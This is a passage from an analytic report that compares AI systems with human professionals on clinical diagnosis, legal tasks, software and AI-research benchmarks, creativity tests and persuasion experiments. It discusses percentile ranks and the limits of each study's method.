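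*Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, a letter to *Science* by allenlimd, objects to how the care cases were marked. The rubric mostly adds points for each item an answer mentions and deducts none for unnecessary tests. One question, about a patient who is losing weight without trying, offers 19 points across 22 items. A scan of the abdomen and pelvis earns one point, the same as asking whether the patient can afford food. If every item were worth one point, a doctor who ordered only the eight most useful tests would score 42%, while a model that listed everything could get full marks.

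This probably explains some of the gap, but GPT-4 scored only 42% with the same rubric. Long lists could explain all of o1-preview's lead only if GPT-4's lists were much shorter. The letter also points out that different people graded the doctors in the earlier studies, and they may have been stricter.

In another experiment, on dangerous diagnoses that a doctor must not overlook, o1-preview did not do significantly better than attending physicians (fully qualified doctors) or residents (doctors in training). But it wrote up its reasoning much better than either group, getting full marks for 78 of 80 write-ups, against 28 of 80 for the attending physicians.

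Together, these experiments support ranking AI above the median doctor at choosing next steps in written cases. The care cases also suggest that AI is in the top quartile, but that result depends heavily on a rubric that rewards long answers.

### Medicine: two doctors in an emergency department

Only the emergency-department experiment compared AI with doctors the researchers had recruited for the purpose. It used the full version of o1 and the records of 76 patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The model and two attending physicians in internal medicine read the same records and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at three stages of each patient's visit. Two other attending physicians graded the lists without knowing who had written them. When asked to guess, one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%, so the blinding worked.

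The table shows how often each list included the correct diagnosis or something very close.

| Stage | o1 | Doctor 1 | Doctor 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Triage, when a nurse decides how urgent the case is | 67.1% (51 patients) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| Assessment by an emergency doctor | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission to a ward or intensive care | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

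o1 beat both doctors at every stage, but at admission it led the better doctor by only two patients. Beating two people can't support a rank above the 22nd percentile, so this experiment doesn't show that o1 was better than the median doctor. Supporting a higher rank would require testing more doctors, because adding patients would only make the three scores more precise.

allenlimd argues that AI's lead shrinks as doctors get more information, but it may also shrink because the correct answer becomes easier for everyone to find. According to an earlier version of the paper, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), the admission records included the treating doctors' own assessments, so by that stage both the model and the two doctors could draw on another doctor's diagnosis.

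The earlier version claimed "superhuman" performance in every experiment, but the published paper dropped that word. Brodeur and colleagues now call the emergency experiment a proof of concept, though they still conclude that language models have "eclipsed most benchmarks of clinical reasoning". They want trials in patient care, because emergency doctors mostly decide how urgent a case is, what to do immediately and where to send the patient.

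Outside experts made similar points in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*. Aldo Faisal of Imperial College London called the evaluation methods exemplary. Gustavo Carneiro of the University of Surrey objected that the press release said the model had outperformed doctors in "emergency room decisions", when it had only given second opinions on written records. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield noted that the paper doesn't examine which patients the model got wrong, so the errors might be concentrated among older people or those with unusual symptoms.

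According to M3 Global Research, another 2026 study, by Rao and colleagues in *JAMA Network Open*, found that language models tend to settle on a diagnosis too early when several are possible. This may be compatible with o1's good results at triage, where the model could list five diagnoses instead of choosing one.

### Medicine: rare diseases, without reference works

In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), Microsoft researchers recruited more doctors but tested them under stricter conditions. They used difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Each case began with two or three sentences about a patient, and the doctor or AI then asked questions and ordered tests until ready to give a diagnosis. A language model with the full case file supplied the answers and made up plausible results for any test the original doctors hadn't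 ordered. Another model graded the final diagnosis as correct if it would lead to largely the same treatment as the true diagnosis.

Microsoft's MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator has one language model play a panel of five doctors. They keep a list of likely diseases, choose tests, argue against the leading diagnosis, watch the cost and check for errors. In one case, a hospital patient had swallowed hand sanitiser. Without the panel, OpenAI's o3 model ordered a brain scan and other tests costing $3,431 and got the diagnosis wrong. The panel asked the patient about hand sanitiser first and reached the correct diagnosis for $795.

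The human baseline came from 21 doctors in the United States and Britain with a median of 12 years of experience. Seventeen worked in primary care and four were hospital generalists. They did an average of 36 cases each from a set of 56. The AI scores below cover all 304 cases, but the researchers found that AI tended to do better on the 56 that the doctors saw.

| | Correct diagnoses | Average cost of tests and visits |
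|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 19.9% | $2,963 |
| Best doctor | 41% | Not reported |
| GPT-4o alone | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| Orchestrator with o3, limited budget | 79.9% | $2,396 |
| Orchestrator with o3, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The AI beat all 21 doctors, which, by the formula for a clean win, supports a rank of at least the 87th percentile among similar doctors tested in the same way. That is enough for a top-quartile claim, but the conditions made the test unusually hard for people.

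Nori and colleagues didn't let the doctors use search engines, AI or any other outside source, because the published cases are online and a search could have revealed the answers. But a doctor faced with an unfamiliar disease would normally look it up, ask a colleague or refer the patient to a specialist. The researchers also asked the doctors to complete as many cases as possible, which may have encouraged them to hurry. The doctors spent about 12 minutes on each case.

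The journal selects its cases because they are difficult and instructive, and all the patients turned out to be ill. The study therefore can't show how often the system would diagnose a serious disease in someone with only a minor complaint. A family doctor who rarely sees these diseases might still be better at recognising that most patients don't have them.

Nori and colleagues describe the system's performance as superhuman, but they call their human results a first approximation. They also ask whether AI with knowledge of many specialties should be compared with one doctor or a whole hospital team. Their study makes only the comparison with individual doctors, and it supports a top-quartile rank among generalists who work from memory on rare and difficult cases.

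### Medicine: a live clinic

*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) tested AMIE, a medical chatbot from Google, with patients who needed care. Between April and November 2025, 100 adults with urgent-care appointments at a Boston clinic described their symptoms to AMIE up to five days before their visit. A doctor watched every conversation and never had to stop one for safety reasons.

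Eight weeks after each visit, the researchers checked the patient's records for the final diagnosis. AMIE's list of possible diagnoses had included it for 90% of patients, and it was in the top three for 75%. Independent evaluators compared AMIE's diagnoses and treatment plans with those of the clinic's staff, without knowing which were which. They found no significant difference in the overall quality of the diagnoses or in the safety and appropriateness of the plans, but the staff's plans were more practical and cost-effective.

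This comparison is between AMIE and clinicians who had access to its work. The staff, who included residents and nurse practitioners, received AMIE's conversation with the patient and its list of possible diagnoses before the appointment, so they could add diagnoses they would otherwise have missed to their own lists. They could also question the patient again and, at in-person visits, do a physical exam, while AMIE had only the text chat.

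With only 100 patients, the study could have missed a modest difference between AMIE and the clinic's staff. The clinic also excluded pregnant patients and anyone with a mental health complaint. The results are encouraging about safety and suggest that AMIE's diagnoses were roughly as good as the staff's. They don't show that AMIE is better than the average participant or the median practitioner, and AMIE did worse than the staff on practicality and cost.

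### Law: seven tasks from law firms

In 2025, Vals AI, a company that tests AI products, published two studies comparing such products with working lawyers. The studies are better evidence about legal work than GPT-4's bar exam result because law firms supplied the questions. The products have changed since, so the scores are for the 2025 versions.

Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, from February 2025, compared four legal AI tools with lawyers on seven tasks. Cognia Law, a legal services company, recruited independent lawyers with suitable skills whom it considered "average". The lawyers received the same instructions and documents as the AI tools and had two weeks to respond. They thought the work came from an ordinary client, so they had a normal reason to do it well. An AI judge checked each answer for the points that law firms had said it should contain.

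| Task | Lawyers | Best AI tool |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1% | 94.8% (Harvey) |
| Summarising documents | 50.3% | 77.2% (CoCounsel) |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7% | 77.8% (Harvey) |
| Extracting information | 71.1% | 75.1% (Harvey) |
| Putting events in order | 80.2% | 80.2% (Harvey) |
| Changing contracts and reviewing changes | 79.7% | 65.0% (Harvey) |
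| Researching company filings | 70.1% | 55.2% (Oliver) |

The lawyers led on contract changes and company filings and tied on putting events in order. When one question asked what had changed in a licence agreement, the lawyers quickly found the single new clause. Harvey also found it but flagged changes that nobody had made, while Vincent AI, the only other tool tested on this task, couldn't tell the new text from the old. Vals AI tested the tools' general assistants on these questions instead of their special features for contract changes, which might have done better. Vals AI also gives a second, lower figure for Harvey on contract changes, 59.4%, which matches 41 of the 69 points checked.

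The table favours AI by comparing the lawyers with the best tool for each task. On extracting information, the four tools averaged 70.4%, slightly below the lawyers. Even Harvey's four-point lead could be due to chance. Vals AI prints a margin beside each score, such as 70.1 ± 5.2 for the lawyers' answers about documents. With *n* points to check and a share *p* of them correct, this margin matches one standard error,

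√(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*) = √(0.701 × 0.299 / 77) = 5.2%.

A 95% confidence interval would be about twice as wide. AI's leads on document questions, summaries and transcripts would hold even with the wider interval. But the margins reflect only the number of points checked, not the possibility that Cognia Law could have recruited better or worse lawyers.

Some of the lawyers' lost marks also came from writing short answers. When asked whether a client could end a contract because of a breach, they correctly said yes but didn't mention that the other side sometimes had time to fix the breach first. All the AI tools mentioned this. The omission could matter to a client, though the client could have asked a follow-up question.

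### Law: research questions

The second comparison, Vals AI's *VLAIR*, covered legal research. An American law firm supplied lawyers experienced in this work, who answered 200 questions about US law and could use any resource except generative AI. At least two lawyers or law librarians graded each answer without knowing who had written it. Accuracy counted for 50% of the score, source quality for 40% and presentation for 10%.

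The lawyers scored 69% overall, and the four AI products, including ChatGPT, scored between 74% and 78%. On accuracy alone, the lawyers scored 71% and the products scored 78% to 81%, according to Alexi, one of the companies that took part.

The lawyers still did better on four of the ten types of question, especially where the answer depended on context, judgement or the laws of several states. One question was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed "broker" in California. The lawyers recognised this as a securities question and got full marks. The AI products scored between 3% and 80%, and some treated it as a real estate question. On another question, about whether a federal agency can regulate non-profit organisations, the AI products scored 80% to 100% and the lawyers only 18%, because the lawyers' answer barely covered the exceptions.

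The AI products' average score was higher than the lawyers' on 75% of the questions. This doesn't place AI at the 75th percentile of lawyers, because it is a share of questions and not of people. Vals AI also reports that AI led by an average of 31 points on the questions where it did better, and the lawyers by 9 points on those where they did better. If these margins covered all the products and questions, AI's overall lead would be about

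0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9 = 21 points,

but the reported lead is only five to nine. Vals AI must have calculated the margins in some other way, so they are a poor guide to how far ahead AI was.

Vals AI concludes that AI can far outperform lawyers on the tasks it does best, but that lawyers are still best placed to handle context and judgement. Critics think the test may have been too simple to support broader conclusions. According to a commentary on Mondaq, most questions seemed to have direct answers that a lawyer could find in under an hour, and nobody could refine a question after seeing the first response. Either lawyers or AI might do better on a long research project.

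Another criticism, made in Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out*, is that the market leaders were missing. Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, and Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025) reports that at least one major company took part but kept its results private. In the February study, LexisNexis withdrew entirely, and Harvey withdrew from the research on company filings, leaving Oliver as the only tool tested on that task. Companies are more likely to withdraw after a bad result than a good one, so the published scores may overstate AI's performance. Vals AI also discloses that at least one participating company in each study was its customer.

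For law, the evidence supports the claim that AI did better than the average participant in legal research and on three of the seven earlier tasks. It doesn't show how AI compares with the median lawyer or the top quartile, because both reports give only one combined score for the lawyers on each task. A score of 69% could mean that every lawyer scored close to 69%, or that a third of them beat every AI product. Vals AI could show which is true by having every lawyer answer the same set of questions and publishing the individual scores.

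## Software engineering and AI research

In software, researchers have mostly compared AI with people by timing professionals on a set of tasks, then finding how long a task can be before an AI system starts to fail. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), most of whom work at METR, introduced the best-known measure of this kind, the time horizon. AI companies and forecasters now cite this measure widely.

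### How the time horizon works

The tasks take people from one second to 30 hours. In one of the shortest, the person picks out the shell script from a list of four files. Writing a program that converts data from one format to another takes about an hour. Speeding up a tool for testing trading strategies by a factor of 30 takes about eight hours. A computer program marks every task.

The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times of the people who completed it, an average that gives less weight to a few very slow attempts. The researchers run each model several times on every task and fit a curve to its successes and failures:

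*P*(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(log *h* − log *t*))).

Here *t* is the time a human takes to do the task, and β measures how quickly the model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the probability of success is 50%, so *h* is the model's 50% time horizon.

In January 2026, METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, meaning it would complete about half of the tasks that take a person that long. Kwa and colleagues had found that a model's 80% horizon is four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. If the ratio is five, Claude Opus 4.5 would complete about 80% of tasks that take a person an hour and about 20% of those that take 27 hours. The model usually works several times faster than a person, so the horizon measures task difficulty, not how long the AI can keep working.

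A model's time horizon doesn't determine its percentile rank, because the horizon doesn't depend on how many people can do the tasks. Suppose a model completes half of all five-hour tasks, which gives it a time horizon of five hours. It would rank near the bottom of the profession if almost every engineer completed nearly all of those tasks, but above the median if the typical engineer completed only a fifth of them.

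### The people METR timed

The original study used more than 800 human attempts, which took 2,529 hours. METR's staff made 249 of them, on the shortest tasks, and succeeded 236 times. The other 558 attempts were on two sets of longer tasks, HCAST and RE-Bench, and 286 of these (51%) succeeded. An appendix counts 286 successes in about 460 attempts on HCAST alone, which would be 62%, but skilled people often failed on either count.

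Contractors who worked in software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity did the longer tasks. Most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they averaged about five years of relevant experience. They were probably better educated than the typical software engineer. On HCAST, METR paid them bonuses for completing tasks and being faster than others, and recorded their screens to prevent cheating.

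But the contractors had never seen the code before. To measure the effect of this, Kwa and colleagues gave contractors real problems from METR's own software and compared their times with those of the staff who maintained it. The contractors took 5 to 18 times as long. One repair took a maintainer 5 minutes and a contractor 81. If that range applied to all the tasks, Claude Opus 4.5's 320 minutes would be 18 to 64 minutes of a maintainer's time. The experiment covered five problem reports in one project, so the ratio may be very different elsewhere.

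Timing only the successful attempts causes an error in the other direction, making a model's horizon too short. Suppose two of four engineers finish a task, in two hours and eight hours, and the other two give up. The geometric mean of the two recorded times is four hours. If the others would have needed 16 and 32 hours, the mean for all four would have been about nine and a half hours. A model that completes this task is credited with completing only a four-hour task.

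Kwa and colleagues expect this error to be largest on long tasks, where people often fail more than half the time. They still left out failures because many contractors seemed to fail for reasons that don't apply to AI, such as boredom or the wrong expertise. The pay scheme also encouraged people to guess quickly or give up and move on to a task where they could earn more. These are sensible reasons for leaving failures out of a measure of task length, but a percentile rank must include failed attempts.

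Human data on long tasks is also very limited. METR expanded its test to 228 tasks in January 2026, 31 of which take people at least eight hours. It had measured human times for only five of those 31 and estimated the rest.

### The newest horizons

The table shows some of the estimates from January 2026.

| Model | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023 version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
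| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | 2 hours | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12 hours |

The choice of tasks affects these figures. GPT-5's horizon was 138 minutes on the older set of tasks and 214 minutes, or 55% longer, on the new one. In March 2026 METR also corrected a statistical mistake that had affected its measurements.

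Newer models have much longer horizons. The February 2026 estimate for Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours. The Decoder reported in May that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

That is near the limit of what the test can measure. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. If a model completes nearly every task, the test can't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

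METR also warns that an eight-hour horizon does not mean AI can do any professional's daily work. The tasks are self-contained and compare AI with someone new to the project, such as a freelancer or a recent hire. In follow-up work, AI did much worse when people judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. A program can pass its tests and still be too badly organised for a company to use.

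### RE-Bench: short and long time budgets

RE-Bench, which METR published in November 2024, compared AI with experts more directly. Both tried to get the highest score they could in a fixed time on seven machine-learning problems, such as making a model train faster or repairing a deliberately scrambled one.

Whether the AI agents or the human experts scored higher depended on how much time they had, because the agents made quick progress and then stalled while the experts kept improving. With two hours, the best agents scored about four times as high as the experts. With eight hours, the experts were slightly ahead. With 32 hours, split across several attempts of which only the best counted, the experts scored about twice as high as the agents.

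These results are out of date, because the agents ran on models from 2024. When Kwa and colleagues used RE-Bench in 2025, they counted a model as successful if it reached the average score of experts who had worked for seven to nine hours. This makes RE-Bench one of the few parts of the time-horizon test that compare a model's work with the average expert's. The comparison may still be slightly unfair to AI, because the experts could use AI tools.

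Agents have since beaten experts on several other problems with a clear score. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites examples including speeding up the training of a small language model and using weaker models to train stronger ones. Newer agents also make better use of long time budgets. In TasteVal, an October 2026 test with a budget of 40 computing hours, 43% of Claude Fable 5.1's runs were still improving after 30 hours, compared with 21% of GPT-5's.

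### TasteVal: experts and AI with the same programmer

TasteVal measures how well people and AI models choose experiments and draw conclusions from them, which is one part of what researchers call taste. To separate this from programming skill, Jaffe and Sherburn gave every person and model the same coding assistant, which runs on Claude Opus 4.8. The person or model being tested describes an experiment in words, and the assistant writes the code, runs it and reports the results. The assistant isn't told whether the request came from a person or a model.

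The test has eight private tasks. A published example, not used in the test, is to choose the best training text for a small language model from a large pool of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. Each attempt can use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful AI chip, within 120 hours of elapsed time. The person or model gets a practice score after each experiment that produces a result, but a separate hidden score determines the outcome.

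Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 people with research experience closely related to their tasks. They had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, NVIDIA, Microsoft Research and the University of Oxford. Each was paid to read about the field for 4 to 16 hours before starting. They were not allowed to use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two people attempted each task, three on average, and the best attempt became the baseline.

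The main result is a "compute multiplier". If the best expert needs 40 hours of computing to reach a score that a model reaches in 20, the model's multiplier is 2. A second figure, the "performance multiplier", compares only final scores. It is 0 for a deliberately simple solution and 1 for the best expert's.

| Model | Compute multiplier (95% interval) | Performance multiplier (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
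| Claude Opus 5.5 | 2.30 (1.15–4.37) | 1.14 (1.01–1.31) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.72 (0.75–3.70) | 1.09 (0.91–1.29) |
| GPT-6 Astra | 1.60 (0.77–3.02) | 1.13 (0.94–1.32) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1.29 (0.69–2.33) | 1.11 (0.91–1.35) |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.84 (0.45–1.78) | 1.01 (0.80–1.37) |
| GPT-5 | 0.12 (0.06–0.21) | 0.53 (0.22–0.73) |
| GPT-4 | 0.03 (0.01–0.08) | 0.22 (0.06–0.55) |

Claude Opus 5.5 is the only model in the table whose intervals are entirely above 1. It was much faster than the best experts, but its final results were only slightly better than theirs. Its compute multiplier is partly indirect, because the researchers compared the newest models with Claude Opus 5 and then converted the result into human terms. The performance multiplier compares each model with the experts directly. An average attempt by Claude Opus 5.5 cost $282, compared with $9,123 for a person, including salary.

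The human scores may be a little low because the experts had to learn an unfamiliar way of working. An automatic monitor rejected requests that were too vague for the coding assistant. It rejected more than five requests per attempt in the best human runs and about 0.5 per attempt for Claude Opus 5.5. Rejections used no computing time, and they became much less common as people gained practice.

### What rank the best expert represents

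The best of three baseliners is at the 75th percentile on average, so a model that matches TasteVal's baseline on a single task is roughly at the cutoff for the top quartile of similar experts. With only two baseliners, it would be somewhat below that cutoff.

Matching the baseline on all eight tasks is harder. In the hypothetical profession used earlier to discuss small samples, a composite that takes the best of three people's results on each of eight tasks would be at about the 94th percentile of individuals. The exact figure depends on how much people's results vary from task to task, but it is very likely above the 75th. The comparison also puts AI at a disadvantage by setting the average of a model's six runs against the best human attempt.

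Luck in recruiting could still have produced a weak baseline. With three people per task, the best one falls below the median one time in eight, though this is unlikely to happen on most of the tasks at once. The paper doesn't list individual scores, so readers can't count how many of the 24 people each model beat. If Claude Opus 5.5 had beaten all of them, the formula for a clean win would support a rank of at least the 88th percentile, but an average lead over the baseline doesn't show that it did.

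TasteVal is still good evidence that the best AI is in the top quartile at this kind of work. The experts came from leading laboratories, so the typical machine-learning researcher would probably have done worse than they did.

The work is narrow, since every task comes with a fixed problem and a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method and the practice scores on four tasks, Claude Opus 5's compute multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54. With so few tasks, the drop could be due to chance. No person tried this version, so experts might have struggled too.

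The researchers also had an AI model check 540 AI submissions for new ideas, and it found none that had invented a component missing from the published literature. It found none among the human submissions either, of which 72% combined known methods, 20% only adjusted one, and 8% changed part of a method. The tasks may not have required originality. The strongest experts were better than the models at telling a real improvement from noise. These experts measured how much results varied between identical runs, while Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment.

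### Open research questions

Kirgis and colleagues tested the parts of research that TasteVal leaves out. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when a model that works with tables is given data unlike the data it learned from. The papers weren't online, so the agents couldn't look up the answers.

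Each agent had to produce a paper good enough for a top conference. It had six days, $3,000 to spend on the language model, a separate computing budget, and web access. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's version and gave it an overall score from 1 to 6. The paper on personas scored 2, a rejection, and the other scored 1, a strong rejection.

The agents did all the engineering without human help. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired faulty computing environments and found relevant literature. This surprised the researchers' colleagues. Nine of the 11 who answered a question about it beforehand had expected the agents to get stuck on errors they couldn't fix. People intervened in other ways, by repairing a bug in the software around the model, extending the deadline by a day and asking for clearer writing.

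The agents failed at deciding what to do with their results. They started with reasonable ideas, similar to those of the original authors, but dropped them after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data and found that none worked. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such method could work, a conclusion its reviewer called "a huge leap".

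AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults, and the agents' own review tool never recommended acceptance. The agents responded by adding caveats instead of starting again. Both agents finished with more than half of their language-model budget unspent.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex software. The model found and used more realistic data but still had most of the same problems. It spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, which left little for testing the best one properly.

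Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them. Both reviewers co-wrote the study and may have preferred their own approach to the question. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of their core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the reviews, and both reviewers were confident in their scores.

The agents' papers fell well short of conference standard, but the study has no human baseline, so it doesn't show what share of researchers would have done better. The original authors worked on their questions for months, and NeurIPS rejects most submissions. A capable researcher with six days might also have produced a paper that deserved a 2.

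### The median and the top quartile

The closest thing to a comparison with the median software engineer is a calculation in an appendix to the time-horizon paper. Kwa and colleagues applied the time-horizon method to the human contractors and got a horizon of about an hour and a half. They consider this artificially low because the pay scheme encouraged people to give up. They would have expected about eight hours, since METR paid contractors for up to eight hours per task.

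The models' horizons of about 12 hours and at least 16 hours are above both figures. The best models therefore probably complete more self-contained software tasks than METR's average contractor did, which is a weaker claim than one about the median engineer. The human horizon pools everyone's attempts, so it can't show how widely the contractors varied or where their top quartile begins. The models' horizons at this length also depend mostly on estimated human times. The comparison is with newcomers to the code, who were many times slower than its maintainers.

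In AI research, the most informative comparison is between two results for Claude Opus 4.8. It matched the best expert on each task in TasteVal, with a performance multiplier of 1.01, but reviewers firmly rejected two papers it wrote in the study by Kirgis and colleagues.

The agents handled the engineering in the second study without trouble, so programming skill can't explain the difference. A more likely explanation is that TasteVal scores every experiment, so an agent can keep trying changes until the score rises. On the open questions, the agents had to judge for themselves whether the evidence was strong enough and whether the answer was interesting. Reviews gave them some guidance but didn't show which of many possible changes would help.

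A top-quartile claim is therefore reasonable for designing experiments on a set problem with a reliable score, but not for research as a whole. Claude Opus 5.5 did better than Opus 4.8 in TasteVal and might also do better on open questions, but Kirgis and colleagues haven't yet reported results for Opus 5.5. To rank AI on such questions, they could give a dozen researchers the same question, six days and the same budget, and ask the original authors to grade all the papers without knowing which came from AI.

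## Creativity, persuasion and reading emotions

Expert ratings of AI, such as the McKinsey Global Institute's, cover creativity and social skill as well as reasoning. Researchers have also tested these abilities directly. Some of their studies include far more people than any test of professional work, but most of the participants are members of the public.

### Creativity as a word test

The Divergent Association Task asks for ten nouns that are as different from one another as possible. A computer represents each word as a vector, a list of numbers based on the words that appear near it in a huge collection of text. Words that people use in similar contexts have similar vectors. The usual score covers the first seven valid words, which form 21 pairs:

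score = 100 × average of (1 − cos θ) over all pairs,

where θ is the angle between two words' vectors. "Rosemary" and "prickle" add more to the score than "shoes" and "soccer". Most scores fall between 50 and 100. People who score well also tend to do well on other creativity tests, such as thinking of new uses for a household object.

*Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* (Bellemare-Pepin, Lespinasse and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with 100,000 people from five English-speaking countries on a test of divergent creativity. Each model took the test 500 times. The human sample was balanced by age and sex, but participants found the test's website through news stories, social media or friends. If creative people were more likely to try it, AI would rank lower in this sample than among the general public.

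| Human group | Where the group's average falls on a bell curve | Models released from January 2023 to June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 50th percentile | Several scored higher |
| Top half | 79th | None scored higher |
| Top quarter | 90th | None scored higher |
| Top tenth | 96th | None scored higher |

The table alone doesn't rule out a top-quartile rank, because a model at the 77th percentile would be in the top quartile and still score below the average of the top half. But GPT-4, the study's best model in the main comparison, averaged 85.6 at the highest temperature (a setting that makes a model's choice of words more random). That was higher than 72% of people, just short of the top quartile.

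GPT-4 also scored higher when the researchers told it to vary the words' etymology, and lower when they told it to use opposites, because opposites such as "light" and "darkness" appear in similar contexts.

The score also doesn't measure how similar a model's lists are to one another. At its normal setting, GPT-4 put "microscope" in 70% of its lists, and GPT-4-turbo put "ocean" in more than 90%. The most common word among people, "car", appeared in 1.4% of their lists. So 500 lists from GPT-4 would vary far less than lists from 500 people.

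### The same score in other samples

GPT-4's rank depends heavily on the human sample. People averaged 76.95 in the 2024 study *The current state of artificial intelligence generative language models is more creative* and 80.86 in *Scaling Language Models Show Diminishing Returns in Divergent Creativity* (Zhuo, Tong and colleagues, 2026). If scores follow a bell curve, 85.6 would be at about the 92nd percentile of the first sample and the 76th of the second, though the studies differ slightly in how many words they score. *Probing the "Creativity" of Large Language Models* (Chen and Ding, 2023) put GPT-4 above 96% of people, with the model set to always pick the most likely word.

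GPT-4 is now an old model, but Zhuo and colleagues tested 35 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, against 26,585 people. They don't list each model's score, but their statistical analysis has a separate term for each model family, so family averages can be calculated. These are about 77 for five OpenAI models, 79 for two Claude models and 83 for Kimi 2.6, the only model in its family. If the researchers scored people and models the same way, those averages are at roughly the 27th, 38th and 65th percentiles of human scores.

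The fitted curve shows performance rising with model size up to around 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) and then falling, although the sizes of the OpenAI and Claude models are estimates. So newer and larger models haven't clearly moved into the top quartile on this test.

### Creative writing, judged by experts

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports a test closer to professional work, in which three language models and 28 writers from Master of Fine Arts programmes imitated 50 acclaimed authors. Then 28 expert judges and 131 ordinary readers compared pairs of texts without knowing who had written them.

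When the models worked from instructions and examples, the experts preferred the human writing in 82.7% of cases. After the researchers trained the models further on each author's complete works, the experts preferred the AI writing in 62%. Ordinary readers preferred the AI writing in both conditions.

These are win rates, like GDPval's, so converting them to ranks requires an assumption about how much luck affects the results. Under the same range of assumptions as before, and ignoring ties, a 62% win rate would put the specially trained models between the 65th and 82nd percentiles of these writers. The models without that training would be at the 12th percentile or lower. A company could therefore make very different claims about the same models, depending on how it prepared them.

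The task was imitation, which suits a model trained on everything an author has written. It didn't test whether the model could develop its own style or keep a reader's interest through a whole novel. AI would probably rank higher among writers in general, because the writers in this experiment were a select group. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), a related experiment, describes writers with their training as an elite sample.

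### Persuasion: debaters and canvassers

The strongest evidence in this area concerns persuasion. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 18,978 text conversations and 6,923 people as the targets of persuasion. Most of the researchers work at the University of Oxford or the UK government's AI Security Institute.

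In the first three experiments, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, chatted with a person or an AI system without being told which, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with AI about a non-political topic. The AI persuaders, which included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Grok 4.20, had instructions to rely on information.

| Human persuaders | Number | Conversations | Shift in opinion compared with control | AI's lead (95% interval) |
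|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 1,108 | 4.7 points | 8.2 (6.7–9.7) |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 993 | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1–7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 1,030 | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1–6.1) |
| The same debaters after coaching | 43 | 1,081 | 9.7 | 4.1 (2.5–5.7) |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 975 | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3–7.5) |

All the human debaters had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. For the coaching, 43 of them practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their own earlier conversations. They then used more facts, but their persuasiveness improved too little to distinguish from chance.

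### A difference in averages, and a rank

The leads in the table are differences in averages, which don't show how many people the AI beat. Hackenburg and colleagues also estimated each person's persuasiveness in the first two experiments. None of their 318 estimates was above the AI's 13.9 points, and the highest was 9.9. (The estimates cover 275 people, because the coached debaters have two each.)

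If the AI truly beats all 56 debaters, the formula for a clean win supports ranking it at or above the 95th percentile of similar debaters. That would justify a top-quartile claim under either reading of the phrase.

The individual estimates are uncertain because each debater had only about 18 conversations in the first experiment. The statistical method therefore pulls each person's estimate toward the group average, which could hide an exceptional persuader. Without that adjustment, three of the 318 estimates were significantly above the AI's. If everyone had been exactly as persuasive as the AI, chance would have produced about 16 such results, so these three are weak evidence that anyone was better.

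People in the same group also differed very little in persuasiveness. The standard deviation between persuaders was about 0.7 points, so being just two points more persuasive than the typical debater would put someone in the top 1%.

Much of the AI's lead came from how fast it presented information. It wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Its high rank therefore applies to text chat without those limits and may not carry over to a doorstep or a courtroom, where nobody can present information that fast.

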